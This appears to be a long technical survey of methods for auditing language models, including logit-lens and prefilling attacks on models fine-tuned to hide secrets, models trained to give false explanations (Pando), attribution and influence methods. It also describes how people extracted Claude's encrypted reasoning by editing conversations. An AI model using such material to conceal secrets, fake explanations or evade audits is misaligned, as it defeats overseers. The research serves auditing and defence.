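Patil and colleagues worked with GPT-J, an open model, and several hundred facts that it knew. For each fact they applied ROME, a method that edits one weight matrix so that the model gives a different answer to one question. By the usual measures the edits worked. They then tried to recover the original answer by collecting 20 candidates in one of two ways. The first was to run the logit lens on several middle layers and take the most likely tokens, or the tokens whose probability rose or fell most sharply from one layer to the next.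 The second used only text: a separate model rephrased the question, and they sampled the edited model's answers to the new wordings. The original answer was among the 20 candidates up to 38 percent of the time with the lens and 29 percent of the time with rephrasing. Even with only one candidate, the lens found the answer 18 percent of the time. With a different editing method and a different set of questions, it succeeded 89 percent of the time.

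The two tests detect different failures. The lens finds facts that survive in the middle layers for the wording the researchers edited, while rephrasing finds facts that survive for other wordings. When Patil and colleagues changed the edit so that it also scrambled the middle layers' predictions, the lens's success rate fell from 38 to 2.4 percent. Rephrasing still recovered 28 percent of the facts, so a developer who checked only with the lens would have wrongly concluded that the deletion had worked.

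A model that plays Taboo needs its secret word to give hints, whereas GPT-J did not need the facts it was meant to lose, so the word is a more promising target for the lens. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, May 2025) tested this five months before the three-model study. The researchers trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each with a different secret word. In one version, the probability of "smile" under the lens rose steeply between layers 30 and 37 as the model wrote its hints, even though the word never appeared in the output. To guess the secret word, the researchers averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over the whole reply, discarded the tokens the model had written, and took those with the highest averages.

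Each method had ten tries at each model, and the main score is the share of models for which at least one try succeeded.

| Method | One guess per try | Five guesses per try |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | – |
| Elaborate prompts written by another model | 17.5% | – |
| Prefilling at the start of a conversation | 15% | – |
| Prefilling after three rounds of the game | 70% | – |
| Another language model guessing from the hints | 95% | – |
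| Logit lens | 35% | 75% |
| SAE | 35% | 55% |

Cywiński and colleagues took these results as encouraging for interpretability, and the lens did recover a word that questioning never produced. But it beat late prefilling only when it was allowed five guesses and prefilling was allowed one. Reading the hints worked best. The researchers reasonably play this last result down, because a model that hides an objective would not give clues to it when asked, but it does show that the taboo game does little to hide the word.

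Prefilling was more than four times as successful once the model had been giving hints for a few rounds. This may be because the word was already active in the model's computation, so the prefix only had to get the model to output it.

### Results on standard and direct prompts

In the October study of three models, the text-only techniques were part of the test only on direct prompts.

| Clues given to the auditor | Word, standard | Word, direct | Instruction, standard | Instruction, direct | Gender, standard | Gender, direct |
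|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 42.1 | 1.1 | 23.7 | 13.4 | 51.8 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 84.0 | 4.1 | 18.5 | 21.4 | 68.2 | 66.2 |
| Closest input embeddings | 85.1 | 2.8 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 55.7 | 57.9 |
| SAE, similar tokens | 84.7 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 57.6 | 60.7 |
| SAE, descriptions | 62.4 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 26.3 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
| Prefilling | – | 4.3 | – | 95.9 | – | 95.5 |
| User persona sampling | – | 7.2 | – | 96.8 | – | 97.7 |

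On standard prompts, the logit lens doubled the auditor's success rate at guessing the taboo word. Cywiński and colleagues tested whether any extra text would have helped by extracting the same kind of clues from the original Gemma, which had no secret. Those clues lowered the auditor's success rate to 19 percent, so the useful signal must have come from the fine-tuning. Some of the gain may still reflect the auditor's weakness, since the larger model that guessed from hints in the May study was right in 54.5 percent of individual tries without using the activations.

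On direct prompts, prefilling and user persona sampling scored above 90 for the instruction and the gender but almost completely failed on the word. The researchers attribute the failure to the fine-tuning, which strongly suppresses the English token for the word. A prefix can bypass a refusal, but the model still has to generate the next token, and it gives the word a tiny probability. The same prefix worked notably better when the prompt asked for the word in another language. The model had learned to avoid a particular token, but prompts could still elicit the idea behind it.

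The researchers give another reason for the white-box methods' weaker results on direct prompts. A model doesn't need its secret word in order to refuse to name it, and information the model isn't using may be missing from the activations. This fits the taboo model, for which every white-box score fell from above 60 to below 5. It doesn't fit the other two models, whose white-box scores are about the same on both sets of prompts or slightly higher on direct ones. The difference is probably due to where the researchers read the activations. They looked for the instruction at the Base64 string and for the gender at words like "my" and "me" in the user's message, which the model processes before it begins a reply, whether or not it refuses. The taboo word doesn't appear in any prompt, and the researchers looked for it at the markers that open the assistant's turn, where a model about to refuse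 may not need to retrieve it. Direct prompts therefore didn't particularly weaken the white-box methods on the instruction and the gender, where they lost because prefilling worked so well.

According to the paper's abstract, white-box methods work best in the third setting, the taboo word. The detailed scores support this only for standard prompts, where no text-only technique was tested. On direct prompts, user persona sampling scored highest, but at only 7.2 percent, so no method did well.

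The three settings also deserve unequal weight. The encoded instruction is the least convincing because anyone can decode Base64 with a free tool, and the original Llama model could already do so to some extent before fine-tuning. A prefix that announces the decoded text may only prompt the model to use this ordinary skill. The researchers ran their comparison with the original models only for the white-box methods, so the size of this effect is unknown. The gender model is a fairer test because its secret comes from training and the prompt doesn't reveal it. The best text-only technique reached 98 percent on this test, and the best white-box one, SAE descriptions, reached 87. Both are far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and the gap between them is much smaller than the gap between SAE descriptions and the logit lens.

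Before the main test, the researchers tried ten prefixes for each model on a separate set of prompts. Wording made a large difference for the gender model, where success ranged from 45 to 88 percent even though the ten prefixes were near-paraphrases. For the instruction, all ten scored at least 98 percent, and for the taboo word, all ten scored zero. The researchers could pick the best prefix because they knew the right answers, and they also chose the layer for the Gemma models by trial. An auditor facing an unknown secret can't tune the method this way and may not even know to ask about gender. Other researchers have built scaffolded versions of these tools, in which a helper model writes many varied inputs. They have also scored the logit lens on models with planted rules.

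Three further techniques barely helped. Adding random noise to the activations to disrupt the concealment mostly made the text less coherent, as did raising the randomness of sampling. Filling the prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant gives away secrets also had little effect, perhaps because Gemma 2 can process only about 8,000 tokens and the method tends to need more.

Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable model might have extracted the secrets in a longer conversation, without any special technique. They also trained each secret into its model in a single round of fine-tuning. A secret that emerged over months of varied training might be spread more thinly through the activations, which would make the lens less useful. It is not known whether such a secret would also be harder to extract by prefilling.

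### Activations for the lens, permission for the prefix

To run the logit lens, an investigator needs the activations at one layer, along with the model's final normalization and output matrix. Anyone can get these from an open-weight model, but usually not from a closed one. The analysis itself is simple. It takes one matrix multiplication per token position and requires no training, labeled examples or theory of what the layers do. An auditor who sees "gold" at the top of the lens's output learns roughly as much about the model's mechanism as one who gets "gold" from a prefix.

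With prefilling, by contrast, the investigator sees only text, but the provider must accept an unfinished assistant turn. Anthropic used to advertise this feature. Its developer guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called prefilling a "unique ability" of Claude's users and recommended it for controlling the format of a reply or keeping a character consistent. Even then, Anthropic did not offer it with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it answers.

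Anthropic withdrew prefilling starting with Claude Opus 4.6, according to the February 5, 2026 entry in its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). A request with a prefilled reply now returns an error. Anthropic suggests replacing prefilling with system prompt instructions or a setting that enforces a given output structure. These help developers who want tidy output, but neither lets an auditor supply the first words of an answer. The release notes give no reason for the change. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June, do not accept prefilling either, and Anthropic warned in October that code relying on it can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5.

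Support for prefilling also varies among other companies and the resellers in between. LiteLLM, a software library that passes requests to many providers, has developers check each model for support, and its *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* gives the example of a DeepSeek model that has it. On the forum of the data company Databricks, an employee confirmed to the user cormierjohn that the company's platform rejects prefilled requests before they reach Claude. An auditor can therefore lose the technique because of an intermediary's decision, even if the model hasn't changed.

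A later restriction affects investigators who edit the earlier part of a conversation. When Claude reasons before replying, the interface returns an encrypted record of the reasoning, called a thinking block, and the customer's program sends it back with the next message. Since Claude Fable 5.1 launched on September 1, 2026, Anthropic has checked whether anything before the block has changed in requests to that model. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, the check covers the system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message, and the request can fail if any of them differs. At first the check applied only to accounts created on or after August 31. With Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, it applies to all accounts.

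Anthropic says in a help-center article, also titled *Preserved thinking*, that the purpose is to prevent distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. A customer could get Claude to decrypt and print its hidden reasoning by rewriting the messages before a thinking block, and operators with thousands of fake accounts did this to collect training material. Anthropic acknowledges that people also edit conversations for legitimate purposes, and it lets them continue if they allow the interface to drop the affected thinking blocks.

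This partly limits what an auditor can do. A wholly invented conversation is unaffected because it contains no thinking blocks for the check to compare. But the check interferes with experiments on real conversations, such as changing one early message and rerunning the last step to see whether the model's decision changes. The auditor can still edit the message, but only by removing the reasoning that followed it, so the two runs differ in that reasoning as well as in the message.

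## Finding which inputs drove a decision

An auditor can prefill a reply with "yes, because" to make a model give a reason for its decision, but the reason may be false. The auditor can more directly measure which parts of the prompt the decision depended on by using occlusion, which needs only queries, or gradient saliency, which needs gradients. The two methods can give different results.

### Occlusion and gradient saliency on small functions

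Let s(x) be a score for the model's output on input x, such as the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Occlusion gives part i of the input the value

s(x) − s(x without part i)

Gradient saliency uses the derivative of the score with respect to that part, ∂s/∂x_i. Researchers often multiply the derivative by the input itself:

x_i · ∂s/∂x_i

This product estimates how far the score would fall if x_i shrank to zero and the slope stayed constant. If the slope changes along the way, the estimate is wrong. In the examples below, deleting an input means setting it to zero.

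| Score | Input | Occlusion of a | Gradient times input for a | Integrated gradients for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a + 2b | a = 1, b = 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| a² | a = 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| min(1, a) | a = 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| min(1, a + b) | a = 1, b = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two methods agree on the first score because it is linear. For a², the slope is 2 at a = 1 but falls to zero as a approaches zero, so the gradient method gives twice the true effect. For min(1, a), the score has already reached its maximum at a = 3, which researchers call saturation. A tiny change in a doesn't affect the score there, although deleting a would remove the whole score.

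Both methods fail on the last score, which resembles a loan application with two faults, each sufficient for rejection. Deleting either fault does not change the rejection, and the gradient is also zero. An auditor would have to delete both at once to see the effect, and a prompt of 20 sentences has 190 pairs to test. Integrated gradients, a refinement shown in the last column, averages the gradient along a path from an empty input to the real one, then multiplies by the input. It splits the credit equally between a and b, but it requires computing the gradient at many points on the path.

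In a language model, each token's input embedding is a list of numbers, and so is its gradient. Multiplying each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adding up the products gives a signed score. The gradient's overall size (its norm) shows how sensitive the output is to the token, but not whether the token pushed it toward "yes" or "no". Occlusion also gives a signed score, but a prompt with a missing sentence may be unlike anything the model saw in training, and the output may change for that reason alone.

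The two methods also need different amounts of computation. Occluding N parts one at a time takes N + 1 runs of the model, while one forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every part.

Saliency methods became popular for image classifiers, where they produce a map of the pixels that supposedly mattered. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several of them in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a classifier's trained weights with random numbers, erasing what it had learned, and found that some methods still produced nearly the same maps. Those maps mostly traced edges in the picture. Plain gradients passed the test, but the failures showed that a plausible map is poor evidence that a method has found what the model relies on.

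### Relevance patching

Plain gradients become less reliable in large networks with many nonlinear steps. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) proposes relevance patching as a remedy, developed to find which internal components of a model matter. The standard method for this task is activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and records how the output changes. This takes a new run for every component. Attribution patching approximates the results for all components with two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient.

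Relevance patching keeps this procedure but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes the output score backward through the network and divides it among the inputs to each layer. To compute this coefficient, the method treats some quantities as constants during the backward pass, such as the divisor that rescales activations and the weights with which the model combines information from different tokens. It also halves the gradient where the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, because the ordinary gradient counts both factors in full. For example, if the score is a² and a = 1, the ordinary gradient is 2. Halving it gives 1, which is how much the score drops when a is deleted.

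Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the approximations with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts about one person giving another an object. The second prompt in each pair swapped the names. For one kind of component in GPT-2 Large, scores from attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, compared with 0.956 for relevance patching. That was an extreme case, but relevance patching did better across all eight models they tried.

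### Models trained to explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether such methods help an auditor predict a model's decisions. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model, each to follow its own hidden rule. Each model answers one of three yes-or-no questions: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Every input has ten named fields, five with two possible values and five with numbers. The fields for a car include brand, color, price and gas mileage.

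Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A one-field rule might approve every used car. A deeper tree might first check the drivetrain, then compare the horsepower with one threshold for front-wheel drive and another for all-wheel drive. The researchers trained each model on 100,000 examples and kept it only if it followed its rule more than 95 percent of the time.

They also controlled what the models learned to say about their decisions. A third of the models learned to add a short, true reason to the answer, a third learned to add a false reason taken from a second tree that shared no fields with the real one, and the rest learned to answer without a reason. In the secret-keeping experiments of Cywiński and colleagues, by contrast, a prefix that got a model to talk usually led it to tell the truth, at least about the user's gender and the encoded instruction.

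For each model, the auditor, GPT-5.1, sees ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool run on those inputs, and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to 90 other inputs, and the score is the share of the model's decisions it predicts correctly. The prefilling tool writes the known answer followed by "because" and lets the model continue for ten tokens. The gradient tool adds up the lengths of the gradients over the tokens in each field. The relevance patching tool does the same with the modified backward pass, without swapping any activations.

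### The elicitation confounder

Zhong and colleagues designed the three kinds of training around what they call the elicitation confounder. If a model would reveal its rule when asked, a white-box tool that finds the rule may appear useful even though asking the model would have worked just as well. A fair test has to compare the tool with the best an auditor could do by asking.

They express this as a limit on how much a tool can add. Let D be the ten examples, V the explanation obtained from the model, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Let Acc* be the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets. Then

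0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone learns about the decision from the tool's output if they already know the examples, the explanation and the new input. If I is zero, the tool cannot improve the best possible accuracy. If I is 0.005 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the tool can improve it by at most √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

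The proof starts from the fact that always predicting the more probable decision gives the highest accuracy. A tool can therefore help only by changing the probability of "yes", and the gain in accuracy is no larger than the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then puts an upper limit on that average, based on how much information the tool supplies.

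The bound applies to a perfect predictor, and GPT-5.1 is not one. A tool may help a real auditor notice something that the ten examples already implied. An improvement in the experiment therefore doesn't prove that the tool supplied information unavailable from outside the model.

### Accuracy with ten examples

The table gives the percentage of decisions predicted correctly, with 90 percent confidence intervals. Each column averages over 240 models.

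| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 ± 2.3 | 73.0 ± 2.3 | 75.0 ± 2.3 |
| Prefilled explanation | 76.4 ± 2.3 | 81.8 ± 2.0 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 ± 2.1 | 79.4 ± 2.0 | 78.7 ± 2.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 ± 2.2 | 75.8 ± 2.2 | 77.6 ± 2.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 ± 2.3 | 72.8 ± 2.3 | 75.5 ± 2.2 |
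| Closest input embeddings | 74.6 ± 2.3 | 73.5 ± 2.3 | 75.1 ± 2.3 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 ± 2.3 | 72.0 ± 2.3 | 74.9 ± 2.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 ± 2.4 | 70.7 ± 2.3 | 75.5 ± 2.3 |
| Tree voting, without a language model | 77.1 ± 2.2 | 76.3 ± 2.2 | 78.5 ± 2.1 |
| Most similar example, without a language model | 65.1 ± 1.3 | 64.7 ± 1.3 | 66.0 ± 1.3 |

Prefilling scored highest when the models had learned to explain themselves truthfully, but it did slightly worse than no tool when they had learned to give false reasons. Relevance patching scored highest in the other two columns. It also added 6.4 points for the truthful models, so the gradient methods didn't depend on the explanations being absent or false.

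The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Circuit tracing, the most ambitious of the three, builds a graph of how features in one layer influence features in later layers and the output. GPT-5.1 received up to about 200,000 tokens of this graph for each model. The researchers also tried other ways of selecting SAE features, including the ranking formula that Cywiński and colleagues used, and got much the same result.

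The gains from plain gradients are under 3 points, and their intervals overlap those of the auditor with no tool. The overlap is weaker evidence against a real gain than it looks, because every method was tested on the same models and examples, and much of the spread comes from some rules being harder than others. An interval for the difference between two methods would probably be narrower, but Zhong and colleagues report intervals only for each method separately.

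The difficulty of the rule affected the auditor's score far more than the choice of tool. For models without explanations, the score fell from 96.6 percent on one-field rules to 60.8 percent on four-field rules with relevance patching, and from 94.4 to 57.2 percent with no tool. Relevance patching still helped the auditor identify the right fields in the hardest rules. It raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly named fields, from 34.0 to 56.7 out of 100 on four-field rules. But a four-field tree contains 15 separate tests, many with their own numerical thresholds, and knowing which fields matter doesn't reveal the thresholds.

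The most instructive comparison is with tree voting, a program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that disagree with any of the ten examples, and has the rest vote on each new input. It uses neither the model's internals nor its explanations. Its scores are within one point of plain gradients in all three columns, and for the models with false explanations it nearly equals relevance patching. The program has an unfair advantage because its designers built in the fact that the rule was a tree. Even so, its success shows that GPT-5.1 did not get everything it could from the ten examples, and some of the gradients' benefit may have come from helping GPT-5.1 reason about those examples.

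### Why gradients helped and the other tools did not

Zhong and colleagues tested whether each tool's scores depended on the planted rule. For the 80 car models without explanations, they used each tool to score every two-valued field. The logit lens score was the average logit of the field's name, and the SAE score was the total activation of features whose descriptions mentioned the field. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores was due to the field itself and how much was due to whether the model's rule used that field.

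| Tool | Variation explained by which field it is | Further variation explained by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| SAE, features ranked by rarity | 32.9% | 0.2% |
| SAE, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The logit lens gave some field names high scores in every model, regardless of the rule. The SAE features often described parts of the input, such as the BMW brand or the car's condition, but an auditor couldn't tell whether the model used them. This is a milder form of the problem that Adebayo and colleagues found in saliency maps, which depended more on the input image than on the trained network.

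Gradients can still mislead on a single input. For one model that approved every used car, relevance patching scored the car's condition 7.85 and its price 6.82, although the price was irrelevant. The auditor needs to compare several inputs to see which field is consistently important.

In a blog post also titled *Pando*, one of the researchers reports trusting the negative results more than the positive ones. Each field in these prompts occupies its own few words, which suits a method that scores tokens. In a real audit, the deciding factor might be the tone of a message or a fact that the model inferred from several sentences. The researcher also acknowledges a weakness in the negative results. The team did not adapt the SAEs, the logit lens or the circuit tracer to the fine-tuned models, partly because of the cost. The SAEs had learned their features from a model without any planted rule,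 so they may have had no feature that corresponded to the rule.

The team also had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search for a better method for about 25 hours. The best method it had after 78 attempts was only one or two points more accurate than relevance patching. It combined relevance patching with prefilling, using the highest-scoring field to write a more specific prefix, such as "yes, because the price".

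### What more queries would have shown

*Pando* did not test occlusion, but Zhong and colleagues used a version of it to establish the right answers. To decide which fields a model used, they replaced one field's value 10,000 times while holding the other nine fixed, and counted the field as relevant if the decision changed more than 1 percent of the time. This procedure needs only queries to the model, and it recovered the fields in the planted trees.

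The auditors could not do the same because the rules of the test fixed their ten inputs. When Claude Code proposed changing field values to probe a model, the researchers told it this was not allowed. The restriction makes the comparison fair in one sense, since every tool works from the same examples. But it removes the main advantage of black-box testing, which is choosing the next input after seeing the previous output.

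Changing each of the ten fields once on each of the ten inputs would take 100 additional queries. That would usually reveal which fields matter in a shallow tree, though it might miss one that matters only in a rare combination. The auditor could then find a threshold by repeatedly halving the range. Locating a price threshold between $5,000 and $100,000 to the nearest dollar would take 17 queries. Zhong and colleagues suggest this kind of adaptive questioning as a next step for the benchmark.

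In the benchmark, the advantage of gradients shrank as the number of examples grew. With three examples, the auditor using relevance patching scored about 10 points higher than the auditor with no tool on the models without true explanations. With ten examples, the lead was 4 or 5 points, and it narrowed further up to 50. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that a backward pass extracts more information from each query when queries are scarce, but it does not show that gradients find dependencies that deletion or substitution would miss.

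### Deletion scores from eleven models

When a developer provides neither weights nor gradients, an auditor might study a similar open model instead. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta asked when this is justified. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families by occlusion. Their main test used BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. They removed each sentence in turn from 3,270 prompts, including the instructions and the question, for a total of 27,516 deletions.

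For each version of a prompt, they calculated the log-odds of the answer:

ℓ(x) = log P("true") − log P("false")

As with any two log-probabilities from the same list, the difference equals the gap between the two logits, even though the auditor sees neither logit. The score of sentence i is then

Δℓ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without sentence i)

Log-odds can reveal effects that sampled answers hide. Suppose the probability of "true" is 0.999 with a sentence and 0.98 without it. The log-odds fall from 6.9 to 3.9, a large change, but an auditor who drew 20 answers to each version would see only "true" in about two out of three experiments. The method fails when an interface returns only the most likely tokens and one of the two answer words is not among them. That affected about 15 percent of the deletions for GPT-4.1, mostly where the model was nearly certain.

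Chlenski and colleagues measured agreement between two models by r², the share of the variation in one model's scores that a straight-line formula could predict from the other's. The median r² over all 55 pairs of models was 0.72 for the log-odds of the answers and 0.45 for the deletion scores. The median for deletion scores fell to 0.17 when the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences. Noise explains little of the disagreement, because repeated runs of the same model agreed far more closely. The researchers conclude that models that agree on an answer often differ in which parts of the input drove it.

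Their further analysis qualifies this conclusion. Two models that can both tell true statements from false ones will have similar log-odds across the whole set, even if their confidence on individual questions is unrelated. Among questions whose correct answer was "false", agreement on answers and agreement on deletions were about equal, at 0.41 and 0.43. Among questions that both models answered correctly and whose answer was "true", the order reversed, with agreement of 0.21 on answers and 0.56 on deletions. It is safer to conclude that deletion scores agree only partly between models, so an auditor can't assume that a closed model has the same reasons as an open one.

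### Attention patterns and causal effects

Chlenski and colleagues also recorded attention in the five open models they ran themselves. Attention is the set of weights with which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. These weights were very similar across the five models, with a median r² of 0.90. But one model's attention to a sentence predicted almost nothing about the effect of deleting that sentence in another model, with a median r² of 0.002. This matters because people often use attention weights to judge which inputs were important to a model.

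This failure arises partly because attention weights are never negative, while deleting a sentence can push the answer either way. When the researchers ignored direction and measured only the size of the effect, average attention explained about 20 percent of the variation. Among sentences in the passage, excluding the instructions and the question, it explained 14 percent. Attention therefore weakly predicts how much a sentence matters and barely predicts which answer it supports.

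Another internal measurement, the distance the final hidden vector moved when a sentence was deleted, did better. The abstract of an earlier version of *Surrogate Fidelity* described this distance, like attention, as only weakly predictive. The later analysis traced the poor result to the instructions, because deleting one moves the hidden vector a long way without changing the answer much. Among passage sentences alone, the distance in one model explained 42 percent of the variation in the size of the deletion's effect in another.

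Chlenski and colleagues call the overall pattern an "access-validity inversion", meaning that signals from inside the model were less informative about causes than deletions anyone could perform from outside. The term is too strong for the comparison they made. They defined the causal effect of a sentence as the result of deleting it, so no other method could score better than deletion. They also did not test gradients, the one kind of internal signal that helped in *Pando*. Their result is evidence against treating attention as an explanation, but it does not show how well other white-box methods would do.

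### When an open model can stand in for a closed one

How well one model predicts which inputs matter to another varies widely between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B, an open model, to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. They ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's own answer depended on a single sentence. In the top third, the same sentence mattered most to both models 82 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent in the other two-thirds. For the top third, the match rate expected by chance was 29 percent, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question matched 63 percent of the time. Results were similar for five other models that the researchers could access only through an interface.

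An auditor can compute this ranking without access to the closed model. Qwen's confidence in its answer, a more obvious guide, did not identify the prompts on which the models would agree. A model can be confident without relying on any one sentence, for instance when it answers "false" because the passage never mentions something. In such cases, there is no sentence to delete that would show what drove the answer. Most of the prompts in the top third of the ranking were ones that Qwen answered "true".

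The substitution also works least well when the closed model answers wrongly and Qwen answers correctly, a case where an auditor is likely to need it. The two models then shared a most important sentence in 40 to 49 percent of the top-third prompts, depending on the closed model, which was no better than in the prompts outside the top third. When Qwen made the same mistake as the closed model, they shared one in 66 to 80 percent of the top-third prompts.

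## Tracing behavior to training data

Occlusion and gradient saliency show which parts of a prompt a decision depended on, but not which training examples led the model to respond that way. Researchers call the search for those examples training-data attribution. Some methods need only a copy of the training data, some also need the model's outputs, and others need its weights and gradients.

### Searching the data without the model

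The simplest approach is to search the data for text related to the output. BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s, scores each document by the query words it contains. Rare words count for more than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. The formula also penalizes long documents, since they are more likely to contain query words by chance. For the query "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", a passage containing "Curie" and "Warsaw" scores high, while "was" and "in" add little to the score.

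Semantic search can also find passages that use different words than the query. A separate network, the embedding model, turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search returns the passages whose lists are closest to the query's.

Neither kind of search uses the model under investigation. If two models had trained on the same data, a search for a given sentence would return the same passages for both, even if only one had learned the fact in that sentence.

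### Matching a reply to the corpus

The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data for its OLMo family of language models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that highlights the parts of an OLMo reply that occur word for word in that data. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool first finds the longest stretches of the reply that occur in the training data. If "was built for the 1962 World Fair" occurs there, the tool ignores the shorter match "was built for". It then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply. These tend to be long or to contain unusual words. For each stretch, it fetches up to ten documents. Finally, it merges overlapping stretches and uses BM25 to rank the documents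 by their similarity to the whole conversation.

Scanning trillions of tokens for every reply would take far too long, so Liu and colleagues sort the corpus in advance, putting the text that follows each position in alphabetical order. Looking up a phrase then works like finding a word in a dictionary. If the whole phrase isn't there, its longest match is in one of the two entries next to where it would have been. Matching and fetching documents takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply.

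Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. A model can produce a common phrase without having learned it from any particular page, and it can learn a fact from a passage and later paraphrase it. Exact matching is also easy to disrupt. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace worked well on 7-token snippets, but in snippets of more than 15 tokens the new names broke the text into short, common fragments, and the true source no longer ranked first.

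### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's loss on a query would change if its developer removed one training example and trained the model again. The query is a prompt together with the answer to be explained. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the approximation as

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where z is the training example and q the query. The last factor, ∇L(z), is the gradient of the example's loss, which shows which way the example pulled each weight during training. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse converts the pull into an estimate of how far the weights would move without the example. Where the loss curves steeply, the other examples hold the weights in place, so removing one has little effect. The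 first factor, the query's own gradient, translates the movement of the weights into a change in the query's loss. A positive score means that the loss would rise without the example, so the example supported the answer.

Suppose a model has two weights and the query gradient is (1, 1). One training example has the gradient (2, 0) and another has (0, 2). If the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, the first example's influence is 1 × ¼ × 2 = 0.5 and the second's is 1 × 1 × 2 = 2. Without the Hessian, both would score 2.

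For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries, making it far too large to store, let alone invert. Some methods leave it out and compare gradients directly. TrackStar compresses the gradients and estimates the curvature from how their entries vary together across many examples. K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature using two much smaller matrices.

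The formula would be unreliable even with an exact Hessian. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier, and the standard corrections change what the formula estimates. It also estimates each example's effect separately. If 50 pages state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the model learned the fact from those pages.

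Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, using a refined version of K-FAC. They found that the influential examples for larger models had more abstract connections to the query, but that an example's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attributed this to errors in the approximation and incomplete training, and also questioned the definition of influence, because a change in the weights does not necessarily produce a matching change in behavior.

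### Stating a fact and changing the answer

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared how well text search and gradient-based methods find passages that state a fact and passages that make the model more likely to produce it. Earlier work had often treated these two goals as one.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a public collection of 365 million web passages, and chose 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. Each method returned ten passages per fact. In one experiment, the methods searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences already labeled with the facts they stated. In the other, the methods searched all of C4, and a separate language model judged whether each returned passage stated the fact.

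To measure a passage's effect, the researchers trained the finished model on that passage for one more step and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They used this method, which they call a tail-patch, because the more direct test of removing the passage and retraining would take too much compute at this scale.

| Method | Wikipedia: facts stated in top ten | Wikipedia: change in probability | C4: facts stated in top ten | C4: change in probability |
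|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3% | +0.41% | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Semantic search (Gecko) | 79.4% | +0.31% | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90% | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| TrackStar without its main curvature estimate | 41.3% | +0.71% | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| The same, without scaling gradients to equal length | – | – | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Sentences labeled as stating the fact | – | +0.52% | – | – |

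Text search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar found raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much. Even sentences labeled as stating the fact had less effect than TrackStar's passages.

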